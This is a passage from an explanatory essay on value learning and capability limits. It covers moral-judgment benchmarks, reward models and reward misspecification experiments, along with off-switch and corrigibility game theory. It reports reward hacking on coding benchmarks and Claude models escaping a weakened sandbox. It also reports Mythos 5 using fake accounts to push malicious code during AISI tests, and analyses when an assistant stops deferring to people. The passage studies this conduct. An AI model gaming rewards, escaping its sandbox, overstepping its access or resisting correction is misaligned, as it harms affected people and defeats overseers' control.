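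Extra size helps somewhat with harder choices. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave 75 model configurations, with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another. The human baseline came from the Moral Machine experiment, which collected 40 million such decisions. For both people and models, Takemoto measured how much each of nine factors, such as age or the number of people, changed the choice. The distance D between a model's nine numbers and the human ones fell with its size S roughly as

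D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model with ten times as many parameters is about 21% closer to the human pattern. Halving the distance would take about a thousand times as many parameters. Size accounts for only half of the variation between models, so some small models are closer to the human pattern than larger ones.

Letting a model reason at length before it answers also reduces the distance, by about 30% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 9% for one with 100 billion, according to Takemoto's fitted equation. A developer who caps the number of parameters but allows unlimited reasoning has therefore limited the system less than the cap suggests.

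A smaller distance is not always an improvement, because a model that ignores social status scores worse if the people in the experiment gave weight to it. The evidence on model size is also mixed. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger and more capable models differed more from a human baseline, but its sample was small and its results are preliminary.

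Models' explanations of their judgments reveal even less about size. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored explanations from 13 models on Kohlberg's scale, which runs from fear of punishment at stage 1 to universal principles at stage 6. A model with 8 billion parameters averaged 5.17 and one with 235 billion averaged 6.00. When nearly every model scores near the maximum, the test cannot distinguish good understanding from fluent talk about principles.

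Small models are less steady, however. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested the effect of adding emotions to descriptions of everyday situations. Negative emotions moved the ratings of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, by three points or more in over 20% of cases, while the ratings of GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash rarely shifted more than slightly. A small model might be enough to stop an assistant from doing something plainly wrong, but an assistant that handles emotional situations, such as family arguments, may need a larger one.

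### Failures in unfamiliar cases

A system can score well on familiar questions with only a shallow understanding of what they mean. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and replaced a few words in each to change its meaning. For example, a man who cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him" became a man who does it "to shave him". They asked 374 people to rate either the old or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

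People's rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. GPT-4o-mini also approved of a campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners almost as strongly as one to free wrongfully convicted prisoners. The four models in the study had correlations with human ratings of 0.97 to 0.99 for the original scenarios, and 0.46 to 0.64 for the new ones.

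People disagreed more about the new scenarios, some of which are bizarre. But each average came from nearly 190 people, so random noise cannot explain such a large drop. All four models are now old, and current ones may well respond to the changed words. The study matters more as a warning about testing, because anyone who had used only the original scenarios would have concluded that GPT-4o-mini understood them almost perfectly.

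Newer models have trouble with differences between cultures. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies to test how well GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could estimate each society's average. The models' estimates differed between societies less than half as much as the real averages did. The models were also poor at predicting which societies approve more of a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking.

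Asking in the local language helped a little, but none of the models reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. Eriksson and colleagues cannot tell whether the models lack the knowledge or the questions failed to bring it out. These were among the most capable models of their time, so raising the capability limit may not solve the problem. An Algerian family would do better to tell the assistant about their customs than to rely on what the model already knows.

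A model can also agree with people about who behaved well, but for different reasons. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models with 867 people, in two groups, who had judged a doctor after a case of fraudulent billing. The doctor either kept quiet or reported the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Models and people largely agreed on when the doctor showed good character. But every model rated the doctor's wish to help others higher when the doctor reported the fraud, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale, while people saw no difference. Reporting also made people more likely to suspect the doctor of wanting to harm a colleague, but it had no consistent effect on the models' judgments of that motive.

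This resembles the problem with Anna's cake, where different accounts of her motives predict the same choice. An assistant may correctly predict whether the family will approve of something but be wrong about why, and the error will become apparent when circumstances change.

### How accurately reward models rank answers

Most tests of moral understanding use ordinary language models, but some are designed for reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In five of the areas, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The sixth area covers questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

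The best model, which has 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1%. It scored 96.7% on safety, which covers when to refuse a harmful request, but only 66.3% on judging whether an answer follows precise instructions. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer averaged 74.7%, close to the 76.1% of a 70-billion-parameter model that Malik and colleagues trained. Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 72.8%. Larger models do better when the training is the same, but better training can make up for a large difference in size.

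Malik and colleagues did not measure how well people do on these questions. *IsoVRBench* (2026) includes a human comparison, but for reward models that judge videos. Researchers altered the videos and had people judge 45 pairs for each kind of change. People's accuracy ranged from 84% to 100%, and they did better than the best of nine reward models on every kind, although for one the margin was only 84% to 80.5%. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models match average human ratings less well when the answers are of similar quality or the raters disagree. Families often face such close calls, for example when choosing between two decent dinners.

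Accuracy on fixed questions only partly predicts how useful a reward model will be. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the results. They then used 17 reward models to train a language model. Reward models with scores from about 50% to 68% gave similar results, and some with high scores did badly because they came from a different base model than the model being trained. A good score is therefore necessary for training to go well, but doesn't guarantee it.

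### Knowing values and caring about them

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 had shown that part of the alignment problem was easier than people at MIRI had expected. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had once described a wish to get one's mother out of a burning building, which may be granted by throwing her out instead of carrying her to safety. Nate Soares had used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 generally does what people mean. He also thought that when people ask it which outcomes are good, its answers were nearly as reliable as an ordinary person's. The later results on American social norms support him, although the rewording study shows how fragile such judgments could be in other models of the period.

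Yudkowsky and Soares replied that Barnett had misunderstood the problem. Yudkowsky said he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the difficulty was making it care, because being able to predict human preferences doesn't make a machine share them. Soares noted that his paper on value learning had already distinguished understanding what people intend from acting on it. For example, the household assistant may correctly predict that Anna would hate anyone reading her diary, but read it anyway because the diary helps it earn a higher reward.

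Barnett answered that he had never accused them of thinking a superintelligence would fail to understand people. His point was about a value function, which gives any outcome a score. A machine that merely understands values might lie about them or say nothing, but GPT-4 gives readable answers, which a developer can use as the score for another system to maximise. Barnett agreed that making a system care about the score is a separate problem, but said MIRI had once treated finding such a function as difficult too.

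One participant in the debate said that "phone a stranger and ask what is good" is also a short instruction, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others replied that a stranger lacks the context and is too slow, whereas a language model can be built into the system and consulted about every decision.

Barnett's argument is useful for designing a limited value learner. A developer can have one model judge outcomes and a separate program make the plans, so the planner needs little understanding of its own. People can inspect the judge's answers before relying on them. This separation doesn't make the planner act on those answers, but it lets the developer test the judge on its own.

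Soares also doubted that a judge as good as an ordinary person would be good enough. He thought it was easier to know that you should call for help when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre than to find concepts that remain worth pursuing when a powerful system optimises for them. Such a system could look for outcomes that people would approve of but that are not good for them. Barnett considered it unreasonable to demand better-than-human moral judgment. Whether human judgment is enough depends on the optimisation pressure, since a judge that is good enough to choose among four menus may not be good enough for a search through a million.

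### Two meanings of human values

Another participant pointed out that the two sides were also using "human values" in different senses. Barnett mostly meant what people say when asked what they value or what they would do in a given situation. Yudkowsky and Soares meant something closer to what people would want after full reflection, with better information and time to work out new moral ideas. Yudkowsky calls a version of this "coherent extrapolated volition."

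For the first meaning, the tests show that language models exceed the minimum in clear and familiar cases, at least by the standards of average American opinion. Models with about 7 billion parameters can already do this for simple moral judgments. The tests do not show that models exceed the minimum for other societies or for the tastes of a particular family, or that a system will act on its understanding of human values.

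For the second meaning, no test has shown that any model has passed the floor. Nobody has a list of what people would want after full reflection, so a model's answers can't be checked against one. As a partial test, Soares suggested training a model only on writing from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. If it invented something like extrapolated volition without having read about the idea, that would be some evidence of deep thinking about values. In 2023 he did not expect the next generation of models to do this.

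A narrow value learner mostly doesn't need the second meaning, and Barnett made a similar point about systems built for limited tasks. The family can also check for themselves whether the assistant has learned what they want for dinner.

### A procedure for testing the floor

A developer can test whether a value learner is above the floor in four steps.

1. Fix the target. The developer should write down whose values the system has to learn, for which decisions, and which mistakes count as serious. For the household assistant, the target might be this family's present wishes about food, heating and appointments. Serving nuts to the child who can't eat them would be a serious mistake, and buying the wrong coffee would not.

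2. Choose held-out cases, meaning cases that the system did not see in training. They should include unusual weeks, such as one when somebody is ill, and pairs of requests in which one changed word reverses the right answer. The number of cases matters too. A system that makes a serious mistake 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 random cases without one. Running the same cases on models of several sizes gives an estimate of the floor, which is near the smallest model that passes.

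3. Compare the results with human disagreement. Several people should answer the same cases independently. If Anna and her husband agree on 80% of dinners, an assistant that agrees with each of them 80% of the time is doing as well as they do. The developer should report the cases where people disagree separately, because a good average can hide poor results on them. In *IsoVRBench*, separate rounds of human ratings of whole videos matched only 59.4% of the time, so a single round would have been a poor standard.

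4. Test under optimisation as well as on fixed questions. The developer can have the system search through 4 menus, then 100, then 10,000, and keep the one it scores highest each time. The family then rates the winning menus without knowing which search produced them. If the system's scores keep rising while the family's ratings fall, its understanding is not good enough for a search that large, even if it answered every fixed question correctly.

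## Finding the point at which greater capability turns a flawed goal harmful

A system that passes these tests is above the capability floor, but its proxy reward still contains errors. A weak assistant may never find the actions for which its proxy reward differs from the family's true reward, while a stronger one with the same proxy may find them quickly.

### Why a better agent can produce worse results

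Suppose the household assistant's proxy reward depends only on how few complaints it gets about food. Here are four things it could do, with invented figures for the true reward on a scale from −10 to 10.

| Action | Complaints per week | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat last week's menu | 6 | 2 |
| Match dinners to each person's tastes | 3 | 6 |
| Serve pizza every night | 1 | 1 |
| Turn off the button for sending complaints | 0 | −5 |

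The weakest assistant only repeats old menus. A better one predicts what each person likes, which halves the complaints and gives the family better dinners. A developer who compared these two would find that complaints work well as a proxy. The next assistant serves pizza because nobody complains about it. The most capable one turns off the complaints button, so nobody can report that dinner contained nuts.

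All four assistants have the same goal, and each picks the action with the highest proxy score among those it can find and carry out. If a stronger assistant can do everything a weaker one can, its best proxy score is at least as high, because it can always choose the same action as the weaker one. But the action it chooses may have a lower true reward.

The drop can also be abrupt. As soon as the assistant finds that disabling the button scores higher than providing good dinners, it switches plans.

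Extra capability does not always do harm, though. A strong assistant might instead find that asking about everyone's plans each Sunday ends complaints, which would also please the family. Whether a proxy has a ceiling, and where it lies, depends on which actions the extra capability adds. This is hard to predict from the proxy alone, so researchers have run experiments.

### Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's experiments

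*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was the first systematic study of how capability affects reward hacking. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward, in four simulated environments. Agents drove cars among human drivers, adjusted social distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and played Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river and shooting enemies. The researchers wrote the true reward for each environment, so they could train an agent on a flawed proxy for it and check what happened to the true reward.

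Of the nine proxies tried, some gave the wrong weight to the right considerations, others replaced one concept with a related one, and one measured the right thing in too small an area.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as capability rose? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
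| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores the political cost of strict rules | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk instead of the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

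The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of these, the agent's behaviour changed sharply at some level of capability. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. The true reward fell for only one of the four proxies with wrong weights, compared with three of the four that used the wrong concept. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a value learner with slightly wrong weights is safer than one that has left something out.

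Pan and colleagues varied the agent's capability in four ways. They changed the size of its neural network and the length of its training. They changed the resolution of its actions by rounding a car's acceleration to coarser or finer steps. They changed the noise in its observations by adjusting how many people the COVID simulation tested at random, which gave the agent better or worse information about the outbreak.

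With longer training, the proxy reward rose while the true reward fell. Finer control of the cars left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More COVID testing also tended to lower the true reward, with no clear effect on the proxy. A developer who watched only the proxy would therefore have seen either an improvement or no change.

The clearest example is a traffic problem in which the agent controls a car joining a highway from a ramp. People want short commutes, so the true reward depends mainly on average commute time. The proxy is average speed, which sounds nearly the same. Agents with small networks learned to merge, while agents with larger ones learned to stay stopped on the ramp. Merging slows the many cars already on the highway, so keeping one car off it raises the average speed.

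A hypothetical example shows how average speed and average commute time can both rise. Suppose nine cars are on a highway 1,200 metres long and a tenth car is on the ramp. If it merges, all ten travel at 24 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stops, the other nine travel at 30 metres per second and take 40 seconds. The average speed rises from 24 to 27 metres per second, counting the stopped car as zero. But if the simulation runs for five minutes, the stopped car waits for all 300 seconds, and the average commute is at least 66 seconds. A car either merges or it doesn't, which helps to explain why the behaviour changed all at once.

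The researchers chose the proxies and tested small networks in simple simulations, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail. But they kept the proxy the same while they changed the capability, so the change in capability must have caused the fall.

### Reward hacking in language models

Language models can show a similar pattern during training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on tasks that a program marks. Two of the models began to cheat when their true reward stopped rising, and two others when it fell. The models cheated less often on a harder set of programming problems. The researchers think this is because cheating is also harder on those problems, so a system may need some skill before it can exploit a flawed reward.

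Comparisons between finished models are less consistent. *SpecBench* (2026) evaluates coding agents on one set of tests they can see and another they can't. An agent that merely fits its program to the visible tests will do worse on the hidden ones, so the researchers use the gap between the two scores to measure reward hacking. Nearly all the models did very well on the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had some. The researchers think stronger models are better at inferring what the specification is meant to achieve.

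*EvilGenie* (2025) also found that more capable models hacked rewards less, at least among Anthropic's reasoning models. All the commercial coding agents it examined hacked far more on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, although it had only nine ambiguous problems and 145 clear ones. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and never exploited a loophole, while GPT-4o completed 79.5% and exploited loopholes 0.9% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, at 13.9%.

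The results in *BAITBENCH* (2026) are much worse. The study planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as test data that nearly duplicates the training data. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest hacking rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. Only two of the seven agents had rates below 50%. A prompt about the validity of the results lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points.

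Anthropic's models are unlikely to have gone from never cheating to cheating three-quarters of the time between versions 4.5 and 4.6. Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the gap. Using leaked data can look like ordinary good work, whereas tampering with a test is plainly cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested models on 21 games with planted loopholes, found that a model's hacking rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another. Some of the loopholes were easier to find than others.

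None of these comparisons between finished models contradicts Pan and colleagues. Newer models differ from older ones in their training as well as their capability, and developers train against the kinds of cheating they already know about. A falling rate shows that a developer can make a more capable model behave better on a particular test, but not what would happen if capability rose and nothing else changed.

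Making the reward model larger does not reliably help either. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs consisting of a good answer and one designed to exploit the model. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, but the largest model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of attack. When the attack consisted of removing expressions of doubt, one 3-billion-parameter model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time, so training an assistant with it would encourage the assistant to sound certain even when it should express doubt.

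### Consistent and random errors

An assistant can fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated which kind of failure grows with capability. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is the scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the model's "error-incoherence". Suppose the family wants the house at 20°C, but the assistant's goal is 23°C. A clumsy assistant that averages 23°C with a standard deviation of 4 degrees has a mean squared error of 3² + 4² = 25, of which 64% is variance. A better one with the same average and a standard deviation of 1 degree has a mean squared error of 3² + 1² = 10, of which 10% is variance.

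Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on questions about science, general knowledge, programming and safety, usually taking at least 30 answers per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. Their mistakes were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although this second trend was noisy. They also trained networks to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective before they could follow it reliably.

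Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is somewhat reassuring for systems with roughly correct goals, but they believe their tasks had no serious errors in the objective. Where the objective is wrong, they worry that its error will come to dominate as greater capability removes the other errors. This concern applies to a value learner with a flawed proxy. For example, averaging the decisions of ten assistants with the same flawed proxy would make the temperature vary less, but the house would still be 3 degrees too warm.

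Multiple-choice questions cannot reveal the effect Pan and colleagues found, either. A stronger model gets the same four options as a weaker one, so it has no new way to do harm. In the heating example, the better assistant is an improvement despite its wrong goal as long as it can only change the temperature, but it becomes dangerous when it can also lock the thermostat.

### The fall in Claude's sandbox escapes

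The best contrary evidence comes from tests that Anthropic reported in November 2026. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment, and Anthropic deliberately weakened one to see whether its models would step outside. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox at these rates:

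| Model | Scenarios with an escape |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The escapes fell even though capability rose. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimates from Anthropic's capability index that Mythos 5.2 is almost twice as likely as Mythos 5.1 to succeed at a given task. So a more capable model can be much less likely to break a rule to finish its work.

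The fall in escape rate fits better with a training change shared by all the recent models than with the newer model being better at recognizing that nobody wants it to use stray credentials. Opus 5.5 is weaker than Mythos 5.2 at some tasks, such as finding security flaws, but has almost the same escape rate.

A case from July 2026 also suggests that understanding was not the main problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of several models with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs, took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Mythos 5 had presumably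 worked out that the maintainer would otherwise refuse.

Both organisations found that newer models behaved much better, but they disagree about why. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced the suspicion that it was being tested more often than Anthropic's other recent models did, apart from Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards.

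Mythos 5.1 escaped in 21% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. If Mythos 5.2 never escapes when it recognises a test, and otherwise escapes as often as Mythos 5.1, it would have to recognise about 85% of the scenarios for test awareness to explain the whole fall. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by the user cheema (2026), reports that in a separate set of audits, awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%, yet it escaped far less often than Mythos 5.1. Better training therefore probably accounts for a good part of the fall. But a deliberately weakened sandbox may be easier to recognise than an ordinary audit, and Anthropic has not estimated how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour.

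A good result on one kind of behaviour is weak evidence about other kinds. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it rated the model's overall misbehaviour as low and similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. The sandbox tests later measured an escape rate of 39%. Mythos 5.1 escaped less often than Mythos 5, but Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

The ceiling also depends on how much damage a failure does. The escape rate fell by a factor of about 13 between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. If an escape by the newer model could do 20 times as much damage, the expected harm would still have risen.

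### Learners good enough to sell

A low failure rate creates a further problem, because people are more willing to use a system that seems to work. *Risks from Approximate Value Learning*, a forum post, considers a learner that has picked up human values well enough to behave properly almost all the time. Its example is a robot that folds towels, a task whose goal is hard to write down. Every second, the robot has a 1 in 100,000,000 chance of deciding to take over the world. It would probably pass a year of safety tests and look like a good product, but on average it would decide to take over after about three years.

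The more of these robots a company sells, the sooner one is likely to fail. A single robot has about a 73% chance of getting through a year without failing, but among a thousand robots, the first failure comes after an average of 28 hours.

Longer testing is impractical. Suppose the company plans to sell 10,000 robots and wants the chance of a takeover attempt in the first year to be below 1%. To be 95% confident of this, it would need about 3 million robot-years of testing without a failure. The company would do better to make sure that a robot that fails can't do much more damage than ruining the towels.

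According to the post, developers without good approximate learning might leave such tasks unsolved or use safer but less effective methods. An improvement in value learning could then increase the total risk by putting more capable robots into more homes. This is only a possibility, and the post also describes partial failures that do little damage. For instance, an AI might not understand the pleasure of eating, or might have learned only some human values but still accept correction. The failure rate is also invented, and a robot that can only fold towels cannot take over anything. The argument matters for systems above the ceiling, where a rare failure can be a disaster.

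### Running a capability sweep

A capability sweep tests the same system at several levels of capability to find where its behaviour becomes harmful. The developer keeps the proxy reward, the tasks and the tools fixed and changes one thing at a time, such as the model's size or how long it may reason. A second sweep can keep the model fixed and add tools. If several things change at once, as they do between commercial releases, the developer can't tell which one caused a change in behaviour.

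At each level, the developer records the proxy reward and a separate measure of the true reward. For the household assistant, the separate measure could be the family's ratings of the week, collected so that the assistant can't influence them. Repeating each task many times separates consistent errors from random ones. The developer should also read what the assistant did, because an average may hide a new strategy. Planting a few different kinds of loopholes, some easy to find and some hard, helps check that the sweep would detect the assistant using them.

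The sweep has to include systems more capable than the one the developer intends to release, or it may never reach the ceiling. These tests can be dangerous, as AISI discovered, so they should run without access to the internet or real accounts. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests.

Sudden changes make it risky to estimate the ceiling from weaker systems. Say the family's ratings average 2.0, 3.1, 4.0 and 4.8 for assistants with 1, 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Extending the trend gives about 5.5 for an assistant with 81 billion. But if that assistant is the first to discover how to turn off the complaints button, the rating could be −5. The smaller assistants never took that action, so their ratings don't reflect its effect.

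Testing each system over more runs may give some warning. If the 9-billion-parameter assistant interferes with the button once in 1,000 runs, and the next size up does so once in 100, the developer can anticipate the problem even though the averages look fine. Behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs will probably show up within 3,000. Pan and colleagues also suggest comparing a new agent's actions with those of a trusted one, and offer some simple detectors as a starting point. Neither method can reveal an action that is impossible for every system tested.

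If the 27-billion-parameter assistant behaves well and the 81-billion-parameter one does not, the ceiling is probably between them, and the developer should set the limit no higher than 27 billion. If every assistant behaves well, the developer has learned only that the ceiling is probably above the largest one tested. Both results apply only to the proxy reward and tools used, so the developer has to rerun the sweep after changing either.

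## Predicting when a value learner stops accepting correction

A capability sweep tests for harmful actions, but a family can recover from many of these if it can still switch the assistant off. Deference is a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. The learning that makes a value learner useful can also remove its reason to defer.

### Assistance games and the off switch

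An assistance game, as defined in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), models a person and a machine as players who receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the person can observe, so the machine has to infer θ from what the person does. Early studies allowed for about ten possible rewards or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales assistance games to about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

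*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this model to analyze when a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine has a candidate action and three options. It can take the action immediately, which includes disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

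Suppose the household assistant wants to move the family's weekly shopping to a new supermarket. The move is worth +10 if the family would like it and −10 if not, and the assistant gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If Anna is a perfect judge, she allows the move only when it is good, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she errs one time in ten, she sometimes blocks a good move or allows a bad one, and deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5. Both values are higher than 2, so the assistant should ask her in either case.

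As the assistant learns more about the family, the advantage of asking shrinks.

| Probability that the move is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a judge who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

At 0.95, the assistant does better by acting than by deferring to the real, fallible Anna. In general, if the move is good with probability *p* and Anna errs with probability *e*, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10(p − e). Deferring is better only while p is less than 1 − e, so the assistant stops deferring once its confidence in the move exceeds the probability that Anna judges correctly. At that point her veto would no longer change its mind. If she vetoed a move that the assistant thought 95% likely to be good, it would conclude that there was a 68% chance she was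 mistaken.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general versions of these results. A machine never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. A machine that is certain what the person wants has no reason to defer unless the person is perfectly rational. For a machine whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

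Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as it gets better, and P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The gain grows with uncertainty and shrinks when the person decides almost at random. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

The assistant defers for longer when a mistake would do more harm. If a bad move would lose the family 100 points instead of 10, the assistant would keep deferring to Anna until it was 98.9% sure. But this protects the family only if the assistant correctly estimates how bad a mistake would be.

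### The cost of keeping a learner uncertain

Greater capability can make an assistant stop deferring to people, either because it learns better and so becomes confident sooner, or because it plans better and so proposes things that people find harder to judge. Anna can tell whether a dinner suits the family, but she may misjudge one in four insurance contracts. The assistant would then stop deferring to her about contracts at 75% confidence instead of 90%.

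A developer could respond by limiting what the assistant learns about the family. If the limit keeps the assistant at a level where 80% of its proposals are good, it will keep deferring, and each proposal will be worth 7 on average. Without the limit, 95% of its proposals might be good, and they would be worth 9 each if it acted on them directly. The limit thus keeps the assistant deferring by keeping it ignorant of what people want, and it may also put the assistant below the capability floor. If the developer could instead make the better-informed assistant defer regardless of its confidence, its proposals would be worth 8.5 each.

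Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off when a designer makes a machine treat evidence about its customer as noisier than it is. The machine defers more readily but is less useful, and its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from. It does best when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has.

A machine that is uncertain about what a person wants may still not defer to them. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant called Rob that may book Alice a hotel worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. Booking it outright is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. This advantage would disappear if Rob misheard her answer just over 1% of the time. Neth also points out that some cautious ways of making decisions can lead a machine to avoid information that might mislead it.

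Private information causes a similar problem. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the machine see different things. Suppose the assistant has seen a recall notice for the family's milk and can't show it to Anna. If it expects her to reject a replacement order as wasteful, it may serve her better by ordering without asking. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that even an aligned machine can resist shutdown for similar reasons.

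These models describe machines that maximise expected reward. Neth observes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously makes them do this, and their deference may depend more on how developers trained them. The off-switch game also assumes that the machine is already trying to serve the person, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls getting a machine to do so a difficult open problem.

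### Obedience with a wrong model of people

The table assumes that the assistant's 95% is accurate. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when it isn't. In the paper's model, a person gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The robot's obedience is the probability that it follows the order.

With a correct model of the person, the best possible robot does at least as well as one that always obeys, and better if the person makes mistakes. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying. In simulations with ten possible actions at each step, robots became less obedient as they learned, until they followed only the orders that were best for the person.

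The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something that people care about. The robot is then less obedient than it should be, and can do worse than one that always obeys. For example, suppose the assistant judges meals only by size and is unsure whether Anna prefers large or small ones. She orders a medium meal because it is healthier. If the assistant assumes that she either always prefers a larger meal or always prefers a smaller one, it will never predict a medium meal as her first choice, so it will treat every order for one as a mistake.

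Irrelevant extra features do much less harm. They make the robot more obedient than it would be with the right model, and it still eventually learns what the person wants. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards a more complex model. Limiting a value learner's capabilities by removing concepts can therefore make it less deferential.

They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys all of its first few orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if that order were the only one it had seen. A robot that estimates preferences in the way they recommend should nearly always pass. If it often fails, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, a robot using this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

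### Carey's faulty machines

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examined machines with errors in their reward functions. Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigible" in 2015 for systems that accept correction and shutdown. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, another name for assistance games.

In Carey's example, a risky plan is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe plan is worth 1. The person knows which value is right and can advise the machine. But 10% of the machines have a sign error that makes them score the −50 outcome as +54, and these machines choose the risky plan whatever the person tells them. So 5% of all cases end in a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative however good the person's advice is.

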